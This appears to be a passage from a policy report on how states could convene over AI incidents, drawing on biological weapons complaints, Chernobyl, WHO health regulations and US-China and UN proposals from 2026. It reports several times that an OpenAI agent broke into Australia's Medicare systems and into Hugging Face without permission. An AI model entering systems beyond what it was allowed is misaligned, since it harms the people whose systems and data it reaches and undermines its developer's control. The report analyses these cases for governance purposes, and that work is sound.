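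The meeting opened on 26 August and did most of its work from 5 to 9 September. It was closed to outsiders and kept no summary records, according to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022). But members published more than 70 papers of their own, so the public can follow the argument much better than the one in 1997.

Russia relied on a dossier of more than 300 pages, much of which it said had come from captured laboratories. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, lists the four matters it concentrated on:

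- an American patent that Russia said could be useful for biological warfare
- collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories that Russia said had little to do with common local diseases
- a Turkish drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol
- money that the US Defense Department had given Ukrainian laboratories under a programme to reduce the risk from old Soviet weapons work

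Much of this was already public. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) begin with a 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry, which the State Department had published. Many of the project descriptions had been on the American embassy's website for years. The United States and Ukraine answered with technical presentations, while Russia, according to Zanders, kept raising new points without advance notice.

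Lentzos grouped the 90 attending states by what they said. Only Russia claimed the treaty had been broken. Eight others, including China, Cuba and Iran, said Russia's questions deserved answers or defended its right to ask them. Forty-two rejected the allegations, 12 supported the treaty without taking a side, and 25 said nothing in public. The meeting ended without consensus on the outcome.

In October Russia became the first member to use Article VI, which lets a member complain to the Security Council. Its draft resolution proposed a commission of the council's 15 members, with less than a month to investigate and report. On 2 November Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten temporary members abstained. With only two of the nine votes it needed, the draft would have failed even without the three votes against. Cuba could hardly have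 got this far in 1997 because, unlike Russia, it had no permanent seat from which to put forward a draft. Even with a seat, it would have faced an American veto on any substantive draft against the United States.

The UN's disarmament office told the council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. It also said that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate, and the Russian delegate used this admission to dismiss its assessment.

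Russia obtained no finding and no investigation, but its opponents had to spend a week answering accusations in front of 89 governments. One diplomat told Zanders that Russia had no interest in the answers and mainly wanted to justify the war and put Ukraine and the United States on the defensive. The diplomat spoke anonymously, and Zanders has advised the Belgian and EU delegations at the treaty's meetings. But he also reports that on 5 September, the first day of substantive talks, Russian delegates were already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the result.

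The American government also claimed success. Price (2022) says in the State Department press statement *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* that the US delegation "effectively exposed Russia's disinformation tactics". The United States had a reason to be open in 2022, because the facts helped its case and most were already public. The meeting therefore provides little evidence of what a member would disclose if the facts hurt its case.

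An AI forum with the same convening right would face a similar problem, because a rule that lets Australia demand an explanation about an American laboratory would also let Russia demand one as often as it liked.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

A nuclear accident differs from these complaints because the state of origin is supposed to come forward first. The Soviet Union did not do so when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Other countries learned of the accident two days later, when a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off a radiation alarm. The dust on his shoes had come from about 900 miles away, according to a Bowdoin College course page. Swedish scientists used the particles and the wind to trace the source to a power plant in the southwestern Soviet Union, but one of them began to doubt his calculation when Moscow did not confirm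 it, according to Kyiv Post. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April.

Western governments were indignant about the delay. Boris Shcherbina, who headed the Soviet investigation, said officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that the contamination would cross the border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Such confusion is plausible in the first hours, and OpenAI offered a similar excuse for its delay in the Medicare case. But it does not explain everything Soviet officials left out later.

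In August the Soviet delegation gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, a long technical account in Vienna that mostly blamed the plant's operators. According to the record of an IAEA session the next month, a delegate regretted the early delay but praised the "copious information" that followed. Minutes published in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) show that Shcherbina had told the Politburo on 3 July that reactors of this type were potentially dangerous by design. The IAEA's safety advisers did not shift the emphasis to the design until 1992. A state can therefore supply a great deal of information and still withhold the part that embarrasses it most.

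The IAEA's members agreed on a new treaty within four months of starting work. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) gives the text. It covers accidents at private companies as well as government sites, so the host state must report for both. Several of its duties leave the state a choice:

| Matter | What the state must do | What it can decide |
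|---|---|---|
| Whether to notify | Tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith" | Whether the release is likely to cross a border and affect safety there |
| What to report | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, the release, the weather, measurements and protective steps | Which details to give in confidence; it owes only the data it has |
| Further questions | Answer an affected country promptly | What is "reasonably practicable" |
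| Smaller accidents, and those with nuclear weapons | Nothing | Whether to report them voluntarily |
| Disputes | Negotiate, then accept arbitration or the International Court of Justice | Whether to opt out of both procedures on joining |

Each member must also keep a contact point available at all hours, which alone would have saved Australia a day and a half in September 2026.

Some governments wanted stricter reporting rules. The Netherlands proposed that states report every accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant, even if the radiation was unlikely to cross a border. The conference sent this and similar proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. The five declared nuclear powers promised separately to disclose weapons accidents that might affect a neighbour.

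Voluntary reporting guidelines had existed since 1984, and the Soviet Union had helped write them. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, argued that an obligation to report was different. The convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, but it gives neither them nor the IAEA a right to inspect the accident site.

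### The release that nobody claimed

In autumn 2017, stations across Europe measured ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not normally occur in air. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, wrote in its notice *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that no country had told the IAEA it was the source, "as required by the 1986 convention". French scientists used the measurements and a model of the atmosphere to place the source between the Volga and the Urals, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*. The Mayak nuclear complex in that region denied responsibility.

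A larger study followed in 2019, using more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. An international commission that included Russian and European experts had met in the meantime but reached no joint conclusion, which ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, regretted. The IAEA said it could not locate the source without factual reporting from a country, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

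The French regulator may have been too confident that someone had broken the convention. The IAEA called the radiological significance of the measured levels "very low", and the duty to report applies only to releases that could affect safety in another country. A government that knew it was the source could therefore argue that it had no duty to report. A threshold that depends on harm abroad lets a state stay silent about accidents that others might learn from.

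Information about weapons work has been even harder to get. In August 2019 an explosion during a missile test near Nyonoksa in northern Russia killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation in a nearby city. Several Russian stations in the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban then stopped sending data. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, Russia accused the network's operator of meddling and said that sharing the data was voluntary. A spokesperson for the operator acknowledged to ABC News that sharing was "not binding", partly because the test ban treaty has never taken full effect. The United States is among the countries that have not ratified it.

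### The health regulations and unofficial reports

The World Health Organization (WHO) administers the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states and allow for the possibility that a state will not report. Before 2007 the regulations required reports only on cholera, plague and yellow fever. When a new illness, later named SARS, appeared in southern China in November 2002, the Chinese government did not tell WHO until February 2003, after WHO had heard rumours from other sources. In April a retired military doctor in Beijing told journalists that hospitals there had far more cases than officials admitted. WHO's members adopted new regulations in 2005.

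Under these rules, a government must assess an urgent event within 48 hours of hearing about it. If it finds the event may be an international emergency, it must notify WHO within another 24 hours. For most diseases, it answers four questions: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, it must notify WHO. It must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza, however mild the event seems. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea of automatic triggers for AI.

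WHO staff scan news reports, messages from doctors and other unofficial sources every day, so they do not have to wait for a government to report a problem. If something looks serious, they ask the state concerned to verify it, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses WHO's offer of help and the risk is grave enough, WHO can share what it knows with other governments. WHO must consult the state before acting on an unofficial report, but it does not need the state's consent.

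The Emergency Committee comes in after that. For each event, WHO's director-general picks its members from a standing list of outside experts. The affected country can present its views and should have at least one expert of its own choice on the committee, but it has no veto. The committee advises on whether to declare an international emergency and what non-binding recommendations to make to governments, and the director-general decides. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although most committee members were against it.

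The arrangement combines a permanent office with a meeting called for one event. It also keeps government representatives out of the decision, which none of the security bodies in the earlier cases did.

### What China told WHO

On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed an online statement by Wuhan's health authorities about pneumonia cases, and WHO's headquarters picked up an unofficial report of the same outbreak. WHO asked the Chinese government about it on 1 January. The government replied on 3 January that there were 44 cases of unknown cause.

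That information was useful and came quickly. But Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by the first days of January, and the government had told them not to publish it. Other countries needed the genome to make tests. A team in Shanghai released it on 11 January without permission, and the government shared it officially the next day. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The Emergency Committee met two days later but could not agree, and it did not advise declaring an emergency until 30 January.

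WHO got much less information about the origin of the virus. In June 2025 its scientific advisers reported that China still had not handed over hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety in the city's laboratories. The regulations require a state to keep WHO informed about an event, but WHO has no power to enter a laboratory or punish a refusal.

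Governments also have reason to fear reporting incidents honestly. South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. A state that hosts AI developers might similarly fear that foreign customers would drop a product whenever the state reported an incident involving it.

### The American exit

The United States has usually reported outbreaks promptly. It told WHO about the first American cases of a new influenza in April 2009, and on 1 April 2024 it reported that a man in Texas had caught bird flu, apparently from dairy cattle. Foreign scientists complained more about the cattle data, because the US agriculture department initially published virus sequences without saying where or exactly when it had collected the samples.

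In January 2022 the Biden administration proposed stricter information rules. WHO could have acted on unofficial reports without first seeking verification from the state, and a state would have had 48 hours to accept help before WHO shared its information with others. Few governments wanted to go that far. The amendments WHO's members adopted by consensus on 1 June 2024 largely kept the existing notification and verification system. They added a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency", a committee of states to help with implementation, and a mechanism to find money for poorer countries.

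President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the government soon told its disease control agency to stop working with it. On 18 July, one day before the deadline, the secretaries of health and state formally rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. They said the changes would let WHO influence American health policy and did too little about Chinese pressure on the organisation. WHO replied, correctly, that it had no power to order lockdowns or override national laws. The amendments took effect in September 2025 without the United States.

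The United States' withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. Congress had required in 1948 that the country pay its current dues before leaving, but it still owed about $260 million. American officials said at the time that they had no plans to return, even as observers, and would work with other countries directly. It is less clear whether the 2005 regulations still bind the United States, because they apply to WHO's members but also allow other states to be parties.

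WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, largely because of the loss of American money. It can still learn about an outbreak in the United States from American news and scientific papers. California also joined a WHO outbreak network the day after the withdrawal. But if the federal government held back laboratory results, WHO would have less standing to ask for them than it had with China in 2020.

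Stone's argument about outside options only partly fits this exit. The United States can afford to collect much of its own health information abroad, so it loses less by leaving than most countries would. But the regulations had not required it to give up anything important, and neither would the rejected amendments. Domestic politics and anger about China's conduct explain the decision better than any burden in the rules. Designers of an AI body therefore cannot assume that lenient rules will keep the United States in.

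### Which rules got information from a reluctant state?

None of them forced a powerful state to give up evidence it was determined to keep. The health regulations came closest. China reported case numbers within days, though it might have done so without the regulations, since the Wuhan authorities had already published a notice. Under the biological weapons procedure, the United States gave an explanation in 1997 but nothing that others could check. The nuclear convention, which may not have applied, produced no admission about the ruthenium.

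Information outside the state's control helped most. Swedish instruments exposed Chernobyl, and European ones narrowed down the source in 2017. In 2020 WHO could ask a specific question because it had already seen reports of the outbreak. Once outsiders know something happened, a government has more to lose by staying silent, and it tends to release the facts it expects others to find out anyway.

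WHO could act quickly because it had permanent staff. It sent its question on New Year's Day, one day after noticing the outbreak. The two biological weapons meetings opened 56 and 58 days after they were requested, close to the 60-day limit, and Soutar cited the passage of time as one reason he could not settle Cuba's complaint. Logs and other digital records can disappear within weeks, so an AI body that had to arrange a meeting before it could ask questions might find little left to examine.

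An AI body would have fewer independent sources than WHO or the IAEA. No network of instruments detects a misbehaving agent from a neighboring country, and OpenAI agreed that Services Australia might never have noticed the Medicare breach. The body's staff would have to rely on victims who keep good logs, outside researchers, rival companies and employees willing to talk. Staff could learn from these sources that something had happened and perhaps which company to ask about, but the record of what the system was doing would usually still be on the developer's servers.

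## What channels for AI incidents exist or are proposed?

By December 2026, governments had announced several ways to handle AI incidents together, but none would let a country like Australia call a meeting about an American company's system. Like any UN member, Australia could take a grave case to the Security Council, but the United States has a veto there. The United States and China had agreed to warn each other directly about serious incidents. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed a call for an institution that could convene governments, but nobody had designed it. The bodies already operating mostly compared testing methods or collected news reports.

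| Arrangement | Members | Who can call a meeting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Both, by agreement | Announced; unclear whether it met in November |
| US-China incident channel | The two governments | No meeting needed, since either side can send an alert | Announced, without public staffing, threshold or procedure |
| Institution to convene states | Open to UN members | Undecided | A call with 33 signatories |
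| UN risk management framework | Open to UN members | Undecided | The secretary-general's proposal |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | The General Assembly sets the dates | Operating; first met in July 2026 |
| EU incident reporting | EU states and developers in their market | No meeting needed, since developers report to the Commission | Operating |
| EU response plan and contact points | EU states | Undecided | Proposals from Finland, Estonia and Hungary |
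| Network of AI institutes | Ten founders, including the US but not China | Members, by agreement | Operating; runs joint tests |
| OECD incident monitor | OECD members, including the US but not China | No meeting needed | Operating; relies on news reports |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to all states | Unclear | China's proposal of 2025 |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | The chair | Operating; Britain chairs in 2027 |

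### The American-Chinese channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Biden's officials had held one such meeting, in Geneva in 2024. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on an incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September.

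The governments then published separate lists of what the leaders had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), states that the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue and would hold the next exchange by November. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that they agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November. Both texts give the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both include an agreement to set up a separate communication channel for incidents.

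Only the American text records a decision to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Both sides probably mean the same systems, because Trump's officials use the new term for AI in general. The difference could still cause trouble if officials later disagreed over whether an ordinary agent counted as super intelligence.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep them under human control. Either government could use the incident channel to quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models.

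A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what would count as a serious incident or what either side should do after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). China's public summary also had not mentioned testing before release.

American specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that got into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese statistics site the way OpenAI's broke into Medicare's, the incident would meet only Triolo's threshold. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an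 incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

Triolo also expected the channel to need its own technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes or new regulators. His other condition, that each government first require its companies to report incidents to it, is only partly met. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but there is no federal equivalent. China's cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, though the authorities wrote them to address damage to networks and data. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up.

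Christopher LaRoche worries that one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A hotline would help prevent that mistake if the other side answered, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Under the September agreement, the two militaries are also to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

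Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue held a session that month. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024, Biden and Xi had affirmed the narrower principle that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an unsigned summary on a market news site, claims a broader agreement on AI safety but cites no official text.

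The US-China channel would increase American influence over other states mainly because they would not be part of it. If a Chinese system caused damage in Canada and Beijing warned Washington, the Canadian government would have to ask the Americans what they had heard. The United States would not gain similar influence over China, because each government would decide what to report about its own developers. The channel would also leave Washington better off if it stayed out of an international consultation body.

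The talks may also depend on trade. Bessent handles tariffs and farm purchases with Beijing as well as AI, and the current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A dispute over chips or soybeans could interrupt the AI talks before officials agree on a threshold.

### Washington's case and Beijing's

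Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, he called it the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and said his government did not want to destroy its potential. He added that it was almost completely good but had some bad elements, which required great care. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were already using.

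The bilateral channel is consistent with this position, since it puts no rules on American companies and involves the only other country whose models come close to American ones. Confidentiality is also easier to maintain between two governments than among thirty. The administration does not seem to think that warning China about accidents means competing with it less. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

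The argument is weakest for incidents in third countries. When an American AI agent entered Australian government systems, a warning from Washington to Beijing would not have helped Australia. Trump's phrase "anything to control or stifle" is broad enough that he could apply it to a consultation body, even though such a body makes no rules for companies.

Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to develop AI for good and keep it under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. In Shenzhen he told Trump that they should prevent AI's security risks together, according to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Beijing also cares about the form of these talks. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that reciprocity, one of the agreed principles of the relationship, means that neither country stands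 above or bullies the other. His remarks appear in Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a supplement that Chinese state media produced. A channel with equal duties for both sides would put this principle into practice, whereas China would be outnumbered in a forum of American allies.

China presents itself to everyone else as the supporter of global governance. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, where states would share technology and coordinate their rules. It would probably be based in Shanghai. Guey and colleagues found little institutional detail in the proposal.

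The Chinese organisation could attract governments that feel excluded from Western forums, and might put pressure on Washington to offer them something better. It would do less for a victim of an American system, because an office in Shanghai, like the Australian government, could not obtain OpenAI's logs. If an incident happened in a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have the same advantages that Washington would have in an American forum. A country that joined both could question both powerful states but could not independently check what either told it.

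### A call for an institution to convene states

The Finnish-Norwegian call of 21 September began with 20 states and the European Commission as signatories. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The first signatories extended beyond American allies. They included Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore, but also Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

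The signatories want companies to face mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

Crossing a capability threshold is different from causing an incident. A model could cross one in a laboratory test without harming anybody, and the agent that broke into the Medicare site may not have crossed any. Read literally, the call provides for a meeting when a model crosses a threshold, but only for shared reports after an incident. Developers do most of the testing, so a company would usually be the first to know that its model had crossed a threshold, and other states would depend on the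 company or its government to tell them.

The signatories left the rest open, including who would call the meeting and whether the institution could start without the United States. If it started without the United States, members could pool what their own agencies knew and put joint questions to a developer. They would have no right to American records, but a company might find it harder to refuse thirty governments than one. However, the signatories agreed only to "explore" the idea, and signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than funding a secretariat.

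Seventeen states and ten AI developers support a similar call from a summit that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in France. The Finnish-Norwegian call addresses companies but does not have them as supporters.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that countries like hers often have no say in rules that affect them, according to Berliner Zeitung. She said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should require an off switch as a condition of buying any AI system. A small state could write that condition into its own contracts without waiting for an international body. But the condition would have little effect on an agent the state had not bought, such as the Medicare agent, which came from a company's test servers.

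### Bridgetown and the UN bodies

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who report each year on the technology's risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year and first met in July 2026. According to Berliner Zeitung, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before.

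These bodies have given more countries a voice, but they are badly suited to handling incidents. The panel assesses existing research and cannot demand logs, and the dialogue meets on dates fixed far in advance. The United States has limited its involvement and voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, arguing that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The panel still started work because the United States has no veto in the General Assembly.

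On 23 November Guterres and Mottley hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. The organisers expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. They left out military uses of AI and planned no negotiated outcome. At the close, Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said more openness about serious incidents and near misses would let countries learn from one another.

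Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, stressed beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. States would use it to build their own national systems. That should make the framework easier for Washington to tolerate, but it would not by itself give anyone the right to ask about an American incident. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to finish the work.

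The summit's Call to Action mainly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Berliner Zeitung notes that the text names no donors for a proposed fund of about $3 billion and that there is no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The newspaper also cites a paper in which Gill and Renata Dwan write that neither the United States nor China backed earlier central safety initiatives. This is true of some initiatives, but both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023.

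Spending on capacity matters for incident response because a warning is of little use to a government that has nobody to read it. Global Issues reports that, according to World Bank figures cited by Gill, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

### What Europe can ask for

The European Union has more influence over American developers than the UN does because it controls access to a large market. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in the EU to report serious incidents to the European Commission. Developers that signed the accompanying code of practice have agreed to report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

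This is the most important exception to American control of the evidence, because the company reports directly to a foreign authority. But the law covers models on the European market, so it may not apply to an unreleased agent like the one in the Medicare case. It also gives a non-member such as Australia no right to see the reports.

Some members want to go further. Before the European Council's first meeting devoted to AI, Finland and Estonia wrote a letter asking for EU measures to respond to serious incidents, according to Calea Europeană, a Romanian news site that relayed a Politico report. Hungary had proposed two more specific steps in October:

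- a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model
- a team of independent evaluators, with security clearance in advance, who could anticipate incidents

The contact points would cost little and would spare governments the trouble that Services Australia had with its inbox. The evaluators could reduce American influence much more, but only if developers gave them real access, and Europe might have to make concessions to Washington on other issues to get it. Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. Finland and Estonia also asked for investment in European frontier models, as a basis for Europe's influence over the future of AI. They seem to doubt that a right to ask questions is enough for a country with no leading developers.

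On 1 December Hungary's technology minister said the EU should speak with one voice and initiate an international agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. His French counterpart wanted Europe to help shape the rules, and the Estonian minister called for a global understanding of the risks, including propaganda and autonomous weapons. These are rather different projects, and an agreement covering all three would take much longer to negotiate than a shared list of telephone contacts.

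### The institutes and the OECD

Government AI institutes have worked together since November 2024, when Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission formed a network. The institutes jointly test models, including AI agents, and compare methods. In late 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Members do not have to notify one another of incidents.

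Australia's own institute learned of the Medicare breach on the same day as the prime minister's office, so the network gave it no early warning. The other institutes may not have known either. But their staff could read a log and would understand each other's tests, which most foreign ministers and their aides could not. If governments want technical staff for an incident body, the institutes are the obvious place to find them.

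Britain has another advantage because American developers have let its institute test models before release, so it can learn about some American systems without going through the US government. Developers can end this voluntary arrangement, and the institute has to consider that before it tells other governments what it found.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has done the most work on common terms for describing AI incidents. In 2024 it published definitions that distinguish an incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which plausibly could. In 2025 it published a reporting framework with 29 criteria. If countries used the same form, they could compare the Medicare breach with the roughly 100 other cases that OpenAI has warned organisations about.

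The OECD's public monitor currently relies on news reports, so it could not have picked up the Medicare breach until Albanese announced it. Large developers also send the OECD voluntary reports under a G7 code, but these describe how a company manages risk in general and do not alert anyone to particular incidents. The United States can easily accept these arrangements because they don't require its government or companies to reveal anything new.

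### Britain and the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in 2027. The G20 has no charter or permanent secretariat. The country that holds the presidency chooses the priorities, provides the staff and writes the first drafts, so the G20 works much like an ad hoc ministerial meeting that recurs every year. The United States and China attend, along with several signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call.

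Britain could use the G20 chair to raise incident reporting with the United States and China without first creating an institution. It hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, and its AI institute could prepare the papers. But the G20 issues statements by consensus, so either power could remove any passage it disliked, and the chair passes to another country after a year. A shared reporting form or list of contact points would be most likely to last, because other members could keep using it after Britain's term.

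The American presidency of the G20 has shown how much power the chair has over which members attend. In November 2025 Trump said South Africa, a full member, would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami. Ten months later South Africa was one of the first states to sign the Finnish-Norwegian call. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December, which would give their governments another chance to settle how their own channel will work.

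### What the developers asked for

Three company heads spoke at the UN Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September. All three wanted better incident reporting but asked for different things, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also proposed secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about new vulnerabilities and threats. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, along with common standards for testing models. He also wanted systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify whether others were keeping their commitments. As a first step, he suggested narrow agreements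 that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Both companies have commercial reasons to want common rules. A single standard would be easier to follow than dozens of national ones, and if every company had to report its accidents, those that disclose them would not look worse than rivals that keep quiet. The proposals may still be sincere, and OpenAI had just faced the consequences of a late report in Australia. But in Xinhua's account, neither man asked for a forum where foreign governments could question a company or its host state. Amodei's threshold would also exclude most cases like the Medicare breach, which hardly mattered to global security.

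Clément Delangue went further and suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He runs Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. His was the only one of the three requests that would give outsiders the evidence itself, which would let a victim check a developer's explanation. Delangue's company promotes open AI tools, so disclosure suits its business better than it suits OpenAI's. Full traces could also expose a victim's private data or show other attackers how to repeat the intrusion.

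Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked the council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. The effect on American influence would depend on who received the reports. If developers sent them to every affected country at once, Washington would lose much of its control over who knows what. If developers reported only to their own government, which then decided what to pass on, Washington would have more control than it had during the Medicare case.

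## Who should be able to call a meeting, and on what evidence?

Most of the arrangements proposed in 2026 leave open who could call a meeting. This matters a great deal to a dominant state, because a body that only consults can embarrass it simply by meeting. The founders also have to decide how serious an incident must be before anyone can call a meeting, and how the other members will learn of the incident.

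### Four convening rules

If any one member can call a meeting, the dominant state can discourage it but not block it. But a hostile member can then put others on the defensive whenever it likes, as Russia did with its complaint about Ukrainian laboratories. Small states could abuse the rule more quietly, for example by demanding a meeting about an American developer to get a better price from that company, or to distract their voters from years of neglected computer security.

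An AI body could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's safeguard against abusive inspection demands. Any member acting alone can demand a surprise inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, so the safeguard is untested.

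The founders could instead require a set number of members to sign the request. In a forum of 30 states that requires five signatures, the United States could stop a meeting only if 26 states, itself included, declined to sign. If the rule required 15 signatures, 16 refusals would be enough. Blocking would be easier in practice, because most governments have no stake in a given incident and would not sign anyway. The state harmed would need a few other states willing to displease the United States, and it might not find them if it belonged to no regional group.

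Requiring a modest number of signatures also does not stop a group with a shared grievance from calling repeated meetings. The UN Human Rights Council holds a special session when 16 of its 47 members ask for one. About a quarter of its first 28 special sessions concerned Israel's conduct in the Palestinian territories, and the United States cited bias against Israel when it left the council in 2018. Whether or not the complaint was fair, repeated meetings on one subject gave the strongest member a reason to leave.

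Under a third rule, the head of the secretariat could call the meeting. A victim that did not want to be seen accusing the United States could then pass its evidence to the staff and let them act. The dominant state could not block the meeting directly, but it could influence who led the secretariat and how much money it had. Article 99 of the UN Charter gives the UN secretary-general a similar power with the Security Council, but holders of the post have rarely used it. António Guterres invoked it over the war in Gaza in December 2023. The council met, and two days after his letter the United States vetoed a resolution calling for a ceasefire.

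If only the host state can call a meeting, the United States can prevent any discussion of its own developers and choose a convenient time for the discussions it allows. Weak states would have little opportunity to misuse this rule because they could rarely invoke it. The rule might still produce some information, since a government that controls the timing may volunteer facts it would withhold under pressure.

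### One request for experts, several for ministers

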